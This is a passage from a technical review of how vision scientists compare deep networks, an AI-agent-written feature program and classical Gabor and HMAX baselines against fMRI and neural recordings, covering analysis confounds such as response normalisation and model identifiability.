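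The evidence is still thin because the published abstract gives no scores, so HMAX could have won by a wide margin or by almost nothing. The abstract also does not identify which layer of HMAX won. If it was the first layer, the winner was essentially a Gabor bank, and the later template-matching stages contributed nothing to the result. Scoring the Gabor stage separately would show which part of HMAX matters.

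### Features written by an AI agent

Mehta and colleagues give detailed figures for early and higher visual areas. They ran their search on LAION-fMRI, a set of recordings from five people who viewed 25,052 photographs between them. The search agent used the language model Gemini 4 Carbon and had no network access and no way to read the brain data. After each attempt, it received the average correlation between predicted and recorded responses, and separate scores for each subject and visual area.

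The resulting program processes an image in four stages:

1. It compresses the pixel intensities and splits the image into a luminance channel, a red–green channel and a blue–yellow channel.
2. It filters each channel at three scales, using centre-surround filters and Gabor filters at eight orientations. It combines the Gabor pairs into energy responses, applies divisive normalisation and takes a logarithm.
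3. From these maps it computes texture boundaries, the curvature of contours, the difference between thin lines and step edges, and which features tend to occur together. From a blurred copy of the image it also classifies the local brightness surface into pits, valleys, saddles, ridges and bumps.
4. It records the mean and the variability of each map within a grid of windows that are smaller near the centre of gaze, which gives 9,996 features.

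The second stage is a classical V1 model with colour. The agent's rediscovery of this model is weak evidence for it, because the agent already knew the neuroscience literature. Mehta and colleagues note that current agents combine known ideas and do not invent new computational principles.

The program was compared with seven classical baselines: Gabor filters without divisive normalisation, Gabor filters with it, HMAX, GIST, wavelet scattering, a set of texture statistics and a model of contour curvature. GIST summarises the output of oriented filters over a coarse grid. Wavelet scattering filters an image, takes the magnitudes of the outputs and filters those again.

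For NSD, Mehta and colleagues froze the program and fitted only the regression from features to voxels. They used the four subjects who had completed every scanning session and tested on 998 photographs, none of which appears in LAION-fMRI. The LAION-fMRI scores below come from a second search, which used three of the five subjects and left the other two for testing.

| Test data | Area | Best classical baseline | Agent's program | Lead in individual subjects |
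|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSD, four subjects | Early | 0.400 | 0.443 | 0.035 to 0.054 |
| NSD, four subjects | Ventral | 0.256 | 0.317 | 0.057 to 0.064 |
| LAION-fMRI, two held-out subjects | Early | 0.472 | 0.518 | 0.044 to 0.047 |
| LAION-fMRI, two held-out subjects | Ventral | 0.309 | 0.409 | 0.096 to 0.105 |

The program beat the best baseline in every subject, which matters more than the averages with only two or four subjects per dataset. Its relative lead in early areas is about 10% on both datasets. In ventral areas it is 32% on LAION-fMRI and 24% on NSD, so some of what the agent found for ventral areas may be specific to LAION-fMRI. This comparison is rough because the two searches produced different programs.

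AlexNet and the program performed equally well in early visual areas on NSD, so explicit features can account for responses there as well as AlexNet does, at least under ridge regression. In ventral areas, the program closed 45% of the gap between the best baseline and AlexNet's score of 0.391. Mehta and colleagues chose both AlexNet layers using data from the three search subjects, before any test on held-out data.

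The program had an advantage over the classical baselines because it was selected using brain scores, while they had no comparable search. Its lead on NSD cannot be simple overfitting to the LAION-fMRI subjects, but it does not show that vision scientists could have predicted these features in advance, which is what a conventional fixed model tests.

Some of the program's lead might come from combining many kinds of feature. To test this, Mehta and colleagues joined all seven baselines into one regression with 18,386 features. In ventral areas, the joint model scored 0.283 on NSD, better than any single baseline but below the program's 0.317. They scaled the seven feature sets to have equal weight but used a single ridge penalty per voxel. Separate penalties for each set might have raised the joint score, so the program's true lead over the combined baselines could be smaller than 0.034.

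### What the program uses in each area

Mehta and colleagues divided the features into 14 computations and measured how much each contributed. A ridge prediction ŷ is the sum of the parts ŷ_c that come from each computation c, so its correlation with the recorded response y splits exactly:

corr(ŷ, y) = Σ_c cov(ŷ_c, y) / (σ_ŷ σ_y)

Here σ_ŷ and σ_y are the standard deviations of the prediction and the response. By this measure, the average Gabor energy in each window contributes about 10% of the prediction in V1. It contributes under 3% in two higher areas, the fusiform face area (FFA), which responds strongly to faces, and the parahippocampal place area (PPA), which responds strongly to scenes. The average surface-shape features contribute 38% in V1 and 15% in PPA.

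These shares depend on how the regression divides credit between features that carry the same information, so Mehta and colleagues also removed one computation at a time, refitted the regression and measured the drop in squared correlation. The table gives this drop as a percentage of the full model's squared correlation. A negative value means the program predicted better without the computation.

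| Computation removed | V1 | FFA | PPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gabor energy, window average | 2.0% | −1.0% | −0.4% |
| Surface shape, window average | 1.5% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Correlations between feature maps | −0.1% | 4.9% | 1.2% |
| Correlations between surface-shape maps | 0.0% | 3.0% | 1.7% |
| Not unique to any one of the 14 computations | 96.0% | 88.2% | 93.5% |

The 38% share for surface shape in V1 is weak evidence that V1 represents the shape of surfaces, because removing those features loses only 1.5%. The program computes them from second derivatives of a blurred image. Such a derivative is a filter with a light centre and dark flanks (or the reverse), much like an even Gabor filter at a low frequency, so the regression can largely replace one with the other. Removing Gabor energy causes only a small loss for the same reason, so that small loss is not evidence that V1 lacks it.

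Correlations between feature maps contribute nothing unique in V1 but 4.9% in FFA. They capture which orientations, colours and curvatures occur together in an image. A plain Gabor bank with a linear regression cannot compute these correlations, which helps explain why Gabor baselines fall further behind in ventral areas. AlexNet's remaining lead probably comes from its depth, since the agent's program runs several one- or two-stage computations side by side. Mehta and colleagues call programming deep hierarchies by hand an open problem.

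### Higher areas and the limits of better networks

Soon after AlexNet appeared, Yamins and colleagues found that networks trained to recognise objects respond to images in ways similar to neurons in inferior temporal cortex (IT), an area near the end of the object-recognition pathway. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) recount this finding in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*. For some years, networks that named objects more accurately also predicted IT responses better.

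That relationship has since reversed. On Brain-Score's IT data, networks predicted neural responses better as their accuracy rose to about 70% on ImageNet, the standard test of naming the object in a photograph. Networks at that level explained about half the variance in the responses, and more accurate ones predicted IT less well. Linsley and colleagues found the same reversal when they tested hundreds of networks from a public library on a different set of IT recordings. EVA-02, a network from 2023 with better-than-human accuracy on their test, matched IT no better than a small network from 2019.

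These rankings compare networks with one another and include no classical baseline. Mendki and colleagues report that, despite the decline, modern networks still model IT better than HMAX, a fixed model, does. AlexNet's accuracy is well below 70%, and it belongs to the period when predictions were still improving. If human ventral cortex follows the same trend, somewhat later networks would outperform the best classical baseline by more than AlexNet did in Mehta and colleagues' comparison.

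### A Gabor baseline in scene-selective areas

The parahippocampal place area (PPA), occipital place area (OPA) and retrosplenial complex (RSC) of the human brain respond more to scenes than to other images. One hypothesis is that they represent the distance and direction of large surfaces such as walls and floors. In 2019, Lescroart and Gallant found support for this using computer-generated videos. Features describing 3D surfaces predicted responses in all three areas clearly better than a Gabor model did.

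Shafer-Skelton, Brady and Serences (2026) repeated the comparison with photographs in *A 2D Gabor-wavelet baseline model out-performs a 3D surface model*. Eight people viewed 300 photographs, mostly of indoor scenes, during fMRI. The study compared three sets of features:

- The Gabor baseline had 300 features, with four orientations at 2, 4, 8 and 16 cycles per image and some features of zero frequency.
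- The global 3D model sorted the pixels into three ranges of distance and nine surface directions, then recorded the proportion of the image in each of the 27 combinations.
- The quadrant 3D model did this separately in each quarter of the image, which gave 108 features.

The 3D features came from depth measurements supplied with the photographs. Shafer-Skelton and colleagues selected images that separated the two 3D models, and these images also happened to separate the global 3D model from the Gabor baseline. The correlation between their tables of image dissimilarities was −0.002, compared with 0.274 for Lescroart and Gallant's validation videos.

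All three models predicted responses in the scene-selective areas better than chance, and the Gabor baseline did significantly better than both 3D models in each area. In variance partitioning, the Gabor features explained significant unique variance in OPA and PPA. The evidence in RSC was weaker, with a p-value of 0.026 against the quadrant model and 0.053 against the global one. Neither 3D model explained significant unique variance in any of the three areas.

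Shafer-Skelton and colleagues then varied the number of voxels, left out voxels that overlapped with other visual areas, corrected for noise, shifted the time window and analysed the two tasks separately. No 3D model scored higher than the Gabor baseline in any of these analyses, even by an insignificant amount. After noise correction, however, the global 3D model made a small but significant unique contribution in PPA.

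None of these checks addresses a possible problem with the cross-validation, which held out whole scanning runs. Each participant completed 36 runs, each long enough for about 160 trials, so each of the 300 photographs must have appeared many times, probably in both the training and test runs. A regression with 300 features can learn the responses to 300 individual photographs much more easily than one with 27 or 108, which could explain some of the Gabor baseline's lead. Keeping all repeats of a photograph in the same fold would remove this doubt.

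The earlier baseline may also explain the difference from the 2019 result. When a camera moves through a scene, nearby surfaces move faster across the image than distant ones. The 2019 Gabor model worked on still frames and could not represent that motion, so some of the responses attributed to the 3D features might have been responses to motion. Using photographs avoids this problem but also removes a natural cue to depth, so the 2026 result may not apply to moving scenes. Another difference is that the 2026 depth maps had no sky, but Shafer-Skelton and colleagues consider this an unlikely cause because one of the earlier 3D models also did well without sky.

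Two earlier studies found something similar with the GIST baseline. Bonner and Epstein (2017) found that GIST predicted OPA better than features describing where a person could walk through a scene, though those features did explain some variance of their own. Henriksson, Mur and Kriegeskorte (2019) found 3D surface information in OPA beyond GIST, but GIST performed surprisingly well. In Lescroart and Gallant's data, the Gabor model scored more than twice as high as GIST. A study that uses only GIST as its baseline could therefore credit 3D features with variance that a better low-level baseline would explain.

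Shafer-Skelton and colleagues suggest that their baseline may have done well by capturing 3D information in the form of depth cues, so its success does not show that scene areas represent only two-dimensional patterns. Orientation and spatial frequency at known positions are cues to depth, because the edges of a corridor converge towards the far end and floor texture becomes finer with distance. A sufficiently dense Gabor bank preserves almost the whole image, including everything needed to work out the layout of the room.

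The result weakens the more specific claim of a 3D representation, because on these photographs the proportions of surfaces at different distances and directions added little or nothing to what the Gabor features predicted. Showing a 3D representation would require a baseline that includes every low-level cue in the images, and images in which those cues and the 3D layout vary independently.

The unique contribution of Gabor features depends on which other features are in the comparison. They explained unique variance in PPA when compared with 108 features of surface layout. In the agent's program, the average Gabor energy explained no unique variance in the same area, because other features built from the same filters could replace it. The Gabor bank beat two 3D models in PPA, but it may not be the best model of that area, since AlexNet was far ahead of every classical baseline in ventral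 cortex as a whole.

### Why the rankings differ

Changing the version of either the baseline or the network can change which scores higher. On Dapello and colleagues' recordings, new filter settings moved a Gabor bank from roughly level with an ordinary ResNet-50 to ahead of every standard network. On Cadena and colleagues' neurons, the scores of VGG-19's first and fifth layers differ by about 20 percentage points, more than three times the fifth layer's lead over the Gabor bank. Adversarial training also changes the result, even with the same architecture.

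The choice of score also matters, and may explain why the two studies that used NSD appear to conflict. HMAX was one of Mehta and colleagues' seven baselines, none of which scored above 0.400 in early areas, and AlexNet scored higher. Mendki and colleagues found HMAX equal to or better than the most modern networks. They got their clearest HMAX result from RSA and analysed V1 alone, while Mehta and colleagues used ridge regression and averaged V1 with neighbouring areas. AlexNet is also not a modern network, so it could outperform HMAX even if newer networks do not.

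Voxels and neurons test different aspects of a model. Zhang and colleagues found the largest network advantage in neurons that prefer curves, corners or crosses. That advantage may mostly disappear in fMRI, where each voxel pools many cells. But the slower timing of fMRI could increase the network advantage. Cadena and colleagues stopped counting spikes 100 milliseconds after each image appeared, when little feedback from other areas had reached V1. The fMRI signal builds up over seconds and could include feedback about objects, which an object-recognition network would predict better than a Gabor bank.

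The images also affect the result. In Zhang and colleagues' stimulus set, 83% of the patterns were something other than bars and gratings, so there were many opportunities to observe responses that weren't Gabor-like. The difference between photographs and textures probably matters less. When Cadena and colleagues trained their network models on one type of image and tested them on another, even training on textures that looked close to noise worked about as well as training on photographs. They tested only network models, so a Gabor bank might depend more on the type of image.

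A crossed comparison could separate these influences. It would score the VOneBlock, Cadena and colleagues' bank, HMAX, VGG-19 and an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on both sets of macaque recordings and on NSD, using both ridge regression and RSA for every model on each dataset. If the VOneBlock beat VGG-19 on both macaque datasets, the filter settings would probably explain the 2019 result. If the ranking changed between the macaque datasets, the neurons or the images would be the more likely cause.

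## When a baseline misleads about brain-likeness

A network can score above or below a baseline for reasons unrelated to how closely either resembles the brain. Most of these problems are visible in the scores, and a researcher can usually test for them with existing data.

### A baseline that is too weak

The THINGS fMRI data come from three people who looked at photographs of single objects. Leutenegger (2026), in *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1*, used ridge regression to predict V1 responses from the first block of a small convolutional network trained to name objects in photographs 32 pixels wide. With the same regression, the luminance-and-contrast bank, which has two numbers per grid cell, scored higher on every grid.

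| Grid | Features in the luminance-and-contrast bank | Its score | Features from the trained network | Its score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 2 | 0.081 | 32 | 0.064 |
| 2 × 2 | 8 | 0.087 | 128 | 0.070 |
| 4 × 4 | 32 | 0.106 | 512 | 0.086 |
| 8 × 8 | 128 | 0.111 | 2,048 | 0.088 |

The pixel and Gabor banks scored at most 0.021, still above the score of about −0.075 for features with no signal. Beating only that Gabor bank would have shown little about the network's brain-likeness, because two numbers describing the whole image outscored the network's 32 features.

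A Gabor bank measures contrast at several orientations and frequencies, so it should score roughly as well as a model that measures contrast alone. If it scores far lower, something is probably missing from the bank or wrong with it. Leutenegger does not explain the gap, but it may arise because Gabor filters mostly ignore brightness. Adding a brightness map to the bank would test this.

The luminance-and-contrast bank's advantage held up on NSD. Leutenegger applied the same regression to all eight subjects' V1 responses to 515 photographs. On the 4 × 4 grid, the bank scored 0.417, the trained network 0.395 and an untrained copy of the network 0.342. The bank beat the trained network in every subject, by 0.012 to 0.039. In an object-responsive region further along the visual pathway, it scored below both networks, so it is a poor baseline for later areas. Leutenegger gives no Gabor score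 for NSD, so the weakness of that Gabor bank is documented on only one dataset.

These results concern a small network and its first block. Leutenegger tested larger networks with RSA but not with ridge regression, and Mehta and colleagues did not include a luminance-and-contrast bank among their seven baselines for NSD. We therefore do not know how close such a bank would come to AlexNet's early layers.

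It is also unclear whether the small network adds anything to the bank. In the joint regression described earlier, the two sets of features shared one penalty. Leutenegger later gave them separate penalties on the THINGS data, which should have let the joint model at least match the bank. In some fits it still scored lower, by up to 0.007, which broke Leutenegger's preset rule for trusting the method. A narrower search over the penalties did not fix this, and Leutenegger did not estimate the network's unique contribution.

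A researcher can guard against a weak baseline by scoring several of increasing complexity: average brightness alone, brightness plus contrast, Gabor energy, and Gabor energy with divisive normalisation. The network should be compared with whichever does best on validation images. It also helps to run the Gabor bank on a public dataset where another group has published a score for a similar bank. On NSD, for example, the best of Mehta and colleagues' classical baselines reached 0.400 in early visual areas, so a Gabor bank that scores near zero there under a similar regression almost certainly contains a fault.

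### How a shared response profile favoured untrained networks

Comparing a trained network with an untrained copy should show what learning contributes. Several groups have reported that the untrained network matches V1 about as well as the trained one, or better. Leutenegger cites Truzzi and Cusack (2020) and Kazemian, Elmoznino and Bonner (2025) for this, and had earlier published a similar result. In *Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model-Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex*, a preprint from August 2026, Leutenegger found that the two networks had nearly equal RSA scores on 32-pixel images, but the untrained one led by 0.030 on 224-pixel images. Leutenegger tested and rejected four explanations for this growing gap, including Gabor-like structure and overall brightness.

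That preprint now opens with a note qualifying its main result. When each network unit is standardised over the images, the gap grows by only 0.002 between the two image sizes, instead of 0.031. The trained network then leads by 0.011 at the larger size. In a later preprint, Leutenegger traces the untrained network's lead to how the analysis normalised the fMRI responses.

Every voxel has its own average response, whatever the image. The pattern of these averages across voxels is a profile that all the trials share, and some images drive it more strongly than others. A simple model of the response pattern to image i is

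xᵢ = aᵢp + sᵢ

where p is the shared profile, aᵢ is how strongly the image drives it and sᵢ is the part specific to the image. Suppose that p and every sᵢ have an average of zero across voxels and a length of 1, and that none of them correlate with one another. The correlation distance between two images is then

Dᵢⱼ = 1 − aᵢaⱼ / √((1 + aᵢ²)(1 + aⱼ²))

The image-specific parts have dropped out, so the distance depends on just one number per image. Suppose half the images have a = 2 (strong) and the other half have a = 1 (weak).

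| Pair of images | Distance with the profile left in | Distance after centring each voxel |
|---|---|---|
| Both strong | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| One strong, one weak | 0.37 | 1.20 |
| Both weak | 0.50 | 0.80 |

With the profile left in, two strong images look alike and two weak ones look different, although both images in each pair drive the profile equally. Centring subtracts each voxel's average over the images. Here that average is 1.5 times the profile, which leaves strong images with a strength of 0.5 and weak ones with −0.5, so two weak images are then as similar as two strong ones.

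Leutenegger measured this effect in the real data, defining the strength of each response, gᵢ, as the cosine between its pattern and the average pattern. When these cosines are close to 1, the distance in the formula above is approximately 2 − gᵢ − gⱼ. In raw NSD responses, the V1 distance table correlated at 0.88 with a table built from this expression. Normalising the responses within each scanning session reduced the correlation to 0.07.

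The same thing happens in the networks, because their channels also have different average outputs. On the NSD images, the untrained network's distance table had a correlation of 0.564 with its own version of the sum, compared with 0.205 for the trained network. The two networks predicted which images drive V1 strongly about equally well, with correlations between network and brain strengths of 0.189 for the untrained network and 0.187 for the trained one. The untrained network gained more from this modest match because response strength made up more of its distance table. When Leutenegger removed the strength component from both the brain's and the networks' tables, the untrained network's lead on raw NSD data fell from 0.116 to −0.009.

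The original THINGS analysis normalised each voxel's responses to average zero over all 9,840 trials of the experiment. But the 720 test images all came from a single session, in which the voxels' averages were not zero, so the responses to those images still shared a profile across voxels. Subtracting that profile reduced the untrained network's lead from 0.030 to 0.005. Subtracting only the differences between runs within the session gave a lead of 0.035.

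The table gives the untrained network's V1 score minus the trained network's, with one presentation of each image.

| Images | Raw responses | Normalised over the experiment | Normalised within session |
|---|---|---|---|
| THINGS, 720 images from one session | +0.100 | +0.030 | +0.005 |
| THINGS, 100 images spread over 12 sessions | +0.078 | 0.000 | −0.007 |
| NSD, 515 images spread over up to 30 sessions | +0.116 | −0.012 | −0.012 |

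Normalising over the experiment works well enough when the images are spread over many sessions, because their average profile is then close to the overall profile. The NSD result on raw responses is the best evidence for this account. Leutenegger predicted the untrained network's lead before downloading those responses, and all eight subjects showed it.

Ridge regression avoids the problem because the profile adds a constant to each voxel. The regression fits a constant for each voxel anyway, and the score is a correlation over images, which a constant doesn't change. Under ridge, the trained network scored higher than the untrained one on both datasets at every grid size tested. On the same 501 voxels in one THINGS subject, the untrained network led by 0.028 under RSA but trailed by 0.029 under ridge.

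If an untrained network or a simple filter bank wins under correlation-distance RSA but loses under regression, the researcher should centre each voxel over the evaluated images, or normalise it within session, and rerun RSA. Centring the model's units is a separate check and may be enough to remove the effect. With raw voxel responses, standardising the networks' units reduced the untrained network's lead to 0.002 on the 720 THINGS images and reversed it to −0.004 on NSD. A Gabor bank needs the same treatment because its filters' energy responses are all positive and have different averages, which may also make its distance table depend heavily on overall contrast.

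Leutenegger also varied the unit normalisation, voxel normalisation and distance measure together, which gave 28 distinct analyses. On THINGS, the 95% interval for the difference favoured the untrained network in 5, favoured the trained network in 9 and included zero in 14, so running only one analysis could have produced any of the three outcomes. On NSD with its standard normalisation, 13 analyses favoured the trained network and none favoured the untrained one.

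The description of an untrained network should also state whether it has stored averages for batch normalisation, which it lacks until someone runs images through it. Leutenegger compared two untrained networks with identical filters, only one of which had these averages. In one THINGS subject, their scores differed by 0.047 under RSA and by 0.002 under ridge regression.

### How much weight the preprint can bear

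Leutenegger is the only author, and neither preprint has been peer reviewed. The main experiments use one small network, and the six larger architectures each have only one set of trained weights. THINGS has three subjects and NSD eight, so the results describe only these people. Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, wrote and ran analysis code and drafted most of the text, and Leutenegger checked the results with reproduction tests.

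Leutenegger wrote down 88 predictions before running the relevant analyses, and 24 failed. Some of the failures bear on the explanation. In one pair of predictions, Leutenegger expected the untrained network to match V1's response strength better than the trained network does. It did not, and Leutenegger only then proposed that response strength takes up more of the untrained network's table. The evidence that the convention changes the ranking is therefore stronger than the evidence for why it does.

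Two observations remain unexplained. On the 720 THINGS images, the untrained network leads by 0.023 under Euclidean distance, which a shared profile cannot affect. It also leads by 0.021 when response strength is removed from the raw THINGS responses. Neither lead appears in NSD.

The August preprint's luminance result has weakened too. Under RSA on the THINGS images, average brightness alone matched V1 as well as the best network did and reached 1.04 times the lower estimate of the noise ceiling. After Leutenegger centred the responses within each run, the score fell to 0.63 times that estimate, and in NSD it was only 0.07 times. The luminance-and-contrast bank kept its lead under ridge regression on both datasets, so that regression is a safer low-level control than an RSA comparison with brightness alone.

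### Scores that cannot identify the right model

Even with a well-built baseline and a correct analysis, the higher-scoring model may not be the better description of the brain. Researchers can test the scoring procedure by replacing the brain with a model whose workings are known. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) did this in *System Identification of Neural Systems* with six networks: three convolutional networks (AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18), a recurrent network (CORnet-S), a vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer, which alternates between combining features and combining image patches.

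Han and colleagues used each network in turn as a stand-in for the brain. They treated the responses of 3,000 units in one of its layers to 3,200 images of synthetic objects as recordings, and used ridge regression to predict them from each of the six candidates. In nearly every case, the correct candidate had the same architecture and training data as the target but different starting weights. The test was much easier than a comparison with a real brain, because the simulated recordings contained no noise and the candidates always included a correct one.

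The correct architecture had the highest median score for most layers, but not for several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S. For some ResNet18 layers, CORnet-S scored highest. A researcher who trusted that score would have wrongly concluded that the system had recurrent connections.

Centred kernel alignment, a relative of RSA that needs no fitting, picked the correct architecture for every target tested. It did much less well when the exact architecture was missing from the candidates, as it is when the target is the brain. Han and colleagues compared 12 convolutional networks with 14 transformers as models of three other networks, to see whether the scores would reveal the right family. With centred kernel alignment, the two families did not differ significantly in seven layers of ResNet34, seven of a large transformer and one of VGG13. With regression, they did not differ significantly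 in six, one and three layers of the same networks.

AlexNet predicted recordings from macaque visual cortex about as well as it predicted another AlexNet trained from different starting weights, even though the second AlexNet is as close a match as one could expect. Similar scores for two models of the brain may therefore reflect the limits of the regression as much as any similarity between the models.

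Across a range of convolutional networks and transformers, the brain scores were close together, with a standard deviation of under 0.03 in each visual area beyond V1. In V1, the networks with a VOneBlock, the Gabor bank sampled from V1 measurements, scored clearly higher than the others. A fixed front end can thus stand out where learned networks hardly differ, but the score alone is not enough to identify which of its properties is responsible.

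Noise makes identification harder. In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) studied human judgements, whose noise they could simulate realistically. Participants saw three photographs and chose the odd one out. A network's prediction is based on how similar its features are for each pair of images, and it is most likely to choose the image outside the most similar pair. For each of 20 networks, they fitted a linear transformation of the features to about 4.5 million of the participants' choices, and adjusted the randomness of the network's choices to match people's. One person's choice agreed with the majority of the others 67.8% of the time.

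They then generated artificial choices from one fitted network, fitted all 20 networks to those choices from scratch, and checked whether the network that generated the data predicted it best. They repeated this 600 times for each dataset size. Guessing would be right 5% of the time. Accuracy rose with more data but levelled off below 80%, even with millions of choices. The errors were systematic, in that some networks tended to be the best predictors of data generated by others, while some tended to be outperformed even on data they had generated themselves.

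Avitan and Golan trace the errors mainly to the fitted transformation, which changes the similarities between images so much that different networks end up making nearly the same predictions. This evidence is about behaviour, and the transformation they fitted can mix every feature with every other. A regression on V1 recordings might do better or worse. Their procedure carries over to a comparison between a Gabor bank and a network:

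1. Fit both models to the recordings.
2. Take the Gabor bank's predictions as simulated responses and add noise until they are as reliable as the real ones.
3. Fit both models to the simulated responses from scratch and note which scores higher.
4. Repeat many times, then do the same with the network's predictions.

The same procedure can give strong evidence for one model but only weak evidence for the other. Suppose the Gabor bank wins in 98% of the simulations based on its own predictions, but also in 40% of those based on the network's. A win for the bank on the real recordings is then only about 2.5 times as likely if the bank is right as if the network is right (0.98/0.40). A win for the network is 30 times as likely if the network is right as if the bank is right (0.60/0.02). Real noise is correlated across voxels, and a simulation that ignores this will probably overstate how well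 the procedure can distinguish the two models.

Another remedy is to test how well a model chosen for one visual area predicts all the others. Höfling and colleagues used this test to separate several networks that tied for first place in most areas, despite differing in architecture, training data and training task. As a reference, they measured how well activity in one area of one person's brain, such as V1, predicts another person's activity in each of 19 visual areas. The resulting profiles of scores were very consistent across people and distinct for different areas.

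No network's profile resembled the brain's as closely as one brain's profile resembled another's. The V-JEPA 2 networks, which are trained to predict missing parts of videos, had some of the highest scores in individual areas, but most of them had poor profiles. Requiring a model to match the best one on both measures greatly reduced the number of candidates.

All 47 models were deep networks, so the study does not show how a Gabor bank would score, but its reasoning also applies to one. Features become more complex along the visual pathway, so a good model of V1 should predict V1 better than it predicts a much later area. A researcher can use the bank and the network's V1 layer to predict every recorded area, keeping the same layer throughout, and compare their scores with those of another person's V1 used as a predictor. A network that ties with the bank in V1 but predicts face-selective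 cortex almost as well as it predicts V1 has a less V1-like profile than its V1 score suggests.

### Unequal feature counts

If a larger model narrowly beats a smaller one, and its lead grows as the researcher adds features of any kind, the lead may come from the model's size. This could be true of Shafer-Skelton and colleagues' Gabor baseline, the largest of their three models.

In Leutenegger's data, the network had 16 times as many features as the luminance-and-contrast bank at every grid size and still did worse, so a larger feature count cannot explain the bank's better result. The extra features could have hurt the network's result. Leutenegger planned to test this by varying the number of features but did not.

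Because features often repeat one another, effective dimensionality can be more informative than the raw count. It measures how many independent directions carry most of the variation. One common formula uses the variances λ along the principal components:

d = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

Three features with component variances of 8, 1 and 1 have an effective dimensionality of 100/66, or about 1.5. Avitan and Golan found that effective dimensionality after fitting helped explain which networks the procedure misidentified. A Gabor bank with thousands of overlapping filters may have an effective dimensionality much lower than its number of filters.

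The most direct check is to plot both models' scores against the number of features. Random projections are better than random subsets for shrinking a Gabor bank, because dropping filters at random leaves gaps in orientation, scale and position. A further control is an equally large bank of random filters. If it scores as well as the Gabor bank, the score is explained by the bank's size and the spread of its positions, not the shape of its filters.

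### Images that mix low-level content with meaning

Photographs of beaches tend to have a bright upper half and a horizontal edge, and portraits tend to have one large smooth shape in the middle. With enough such images, a Gabor bank can therefore predict responses in an area that represents scenes or faces. Features that name objects can also predict responses in low-level visual areas, as the movie labels did in Dupré la Tour and colleagues' example.

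High scores for very different models in the same brain area are a sign of this problem, especially if variance partitioning shows that the models share most of the explained variance. A researcher can check for it before collecting brain data by trying to predict each image's category from its Gabor features alone. If this works well on held-out images, the image set cannot cleanly separate low-level content from meaning. Another quick test is to correlate the two models' dissimilarity tables, as Shafer-Skelton and colleagues did.

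Removing meaning altogether has a cost. Han and colleagues repeated their test with different kinds of images and measured how clearly each kind singled out the correct network:

I = (s_match − s_other) / (s_match + s_other)

Here s_match is the correct candidate's score and s_other is the average score of the other candidates. Scores of 0.8 and 0.6 give an index of 0.14, and equal scores give 0. Textures and noise gave a lower index than synthetic objects or natural photographs for every target network, even for early layers, which textures and noise might seem to suit. Photographs from the web worked as well as the networks' training images, and often better.

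This matters for Gabor baselines because Brain-Score's V1 recordings used textures and noise. On those recordings, the VOneBlock beat every network with standard training, but its lead might be smaller or larger on photographs. Some of the difference in Han and colleagues' comparison may come from the number of images, since the texture set had only 135 and the others had at least 3,000.

Images chosen to distinguish the models may work better than either kind. Han and colleagues suggest designing stimuli for which two models make different predictions, instead of measuring overall fit. To compare a Gabor bank with a network, a researcher could select photographs that produce similar responses in the bank but different responses in the network, and others for which the reverse holds. The models' predictions would then differ for a large share of the images, and the recordings could show which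 predictions are right.

### Unreliable recordings

Noise lowers every model's score and narrows the gaps between them, so models that tie on noisy recordings may differ greatly. In the THINGS data, the trained network's RSA lead in V1 (with standardised units) grew steadily as Leutenegger averaged more presentations of the same 100 images.

| Presentations averaged | Trained network's lead |
|---|---|
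| 1 | 0.016 |
| 2 | 0.025 |
| 4 | 0.040 |
| 6 | 0.054 |
| 12 | 0.073 |

A study with one presentation per image would have found less than a quarter of the difference found with twelve. The twelve-presentation estimate is still imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.028 to 0.121, because there were only 100 images. Any dataset with repeats allows the same check. If the difference is still growing at the largest number of repeats, the reported value is probably too small.

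A low noise ceiling is an earlier sign that a baseline's score may mislead. For V1 under RSA, the lower estimate of the ceiling was 0.051 in THINGS, where each of the 720 images appeared once. In NSD it was 0.269 with single presentations and 0.516 with the average of three. When the ceiling is near 0.05, a model can reach it by capturing a single property such as brightness, and a change in normalisation can move the scores by more than the whole range. Reaching the ceiling in such data is therefore weak evidence that a baseline is brain-like.

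One noisy subject can also distort the average. In the third THINGS subject, Leutenegger found only 286 reliable V1 voxels, versus 501 and 518 in the other two. On the 4 × 4 grid, the luminance-and-contrast bank scored 0.155, 0.132 and 0.030 in the three subjects, so the reported average of 0.106 represents none of them well. The bank outscored the trained network in all three subjects, which is more informative than the average.

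Some of the apparent signal may come from the order in which subjects saw the images. In another THINGS subject, the V1 dissimilarity table correlated at 0.139 with how far apart the images appeared in the session, while no network in the main analysis scored above 0.053. Two of the subjects saw the images in the same order, so this effect could have made their brains look more alike than they are. Using a new random order for each subject prevents this. Removing the order effect changed the difference between the two networks by only 0.0007, but a researcher would have to check to know that.

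### When a fitted readout is the right test

Despite these identification failures, regression is a legitimate way to compare models with the brain when the question is what information a set of features contains. If the question is whether oriented contrast can predict V1's responses, for example, it doesn't matter whether any single filter matches a neuron or whether the filters are in the right proportions, and fitting the weights removes those differences.

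There are also good reasons to allow some fitting when the question is about similarity. Avitan and Golan point out that a network is unlikely to reproduce the brain's representation exactly without adjustment, even if it processes images in much the same way. People's brains also differ, so without any fitting, one person's brain might fail as a model of another's. The shared-profile problem also shows that a score without fitting can be less trustworthy than one with it.

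Höfling and colleagues distinguish between a tool that predicts brain responses and a model of how the brain computes them. High scores may be enough for a tool. If the aim is to predict how a patch of V1 will respond to new photographs, the best-scoring features are the right choice, whatever their origin. A claim about computation needs more evidence, such as a matching profile across areas or an experiment that changes the images so that the two models predict different responses.

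"Information" also has a narrow meaning here. A dense Gabor bank preserves nearly everything in an image, including which objects it shows, but a linear regression can use only what a weighted sum of the bank's outputs can extract. If a network predicts ventral cortex responses better than the Gabor bank does, it has put useful information into a form that the regression can learn to use from the available images. The Gabor bank may contain the same information in a form that needs further processing. More training images or a nonlinear readout could shrink the gap without any change to either model.

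## Comparing the tuning of learned units with Gabor filters and V1 neurons

Researchers can also compare a network with V1 without fitting anything to recordings. They show the network gratings, as a physiologist would when studying a cell, and measure how each unit's response changes with orientation. They can then compare the results with those from a Gabor bank and with published measurements of V1 neurons. This tests individual units, whose properties are hidden when a regression combines their responses.

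### Showing gratings to a network

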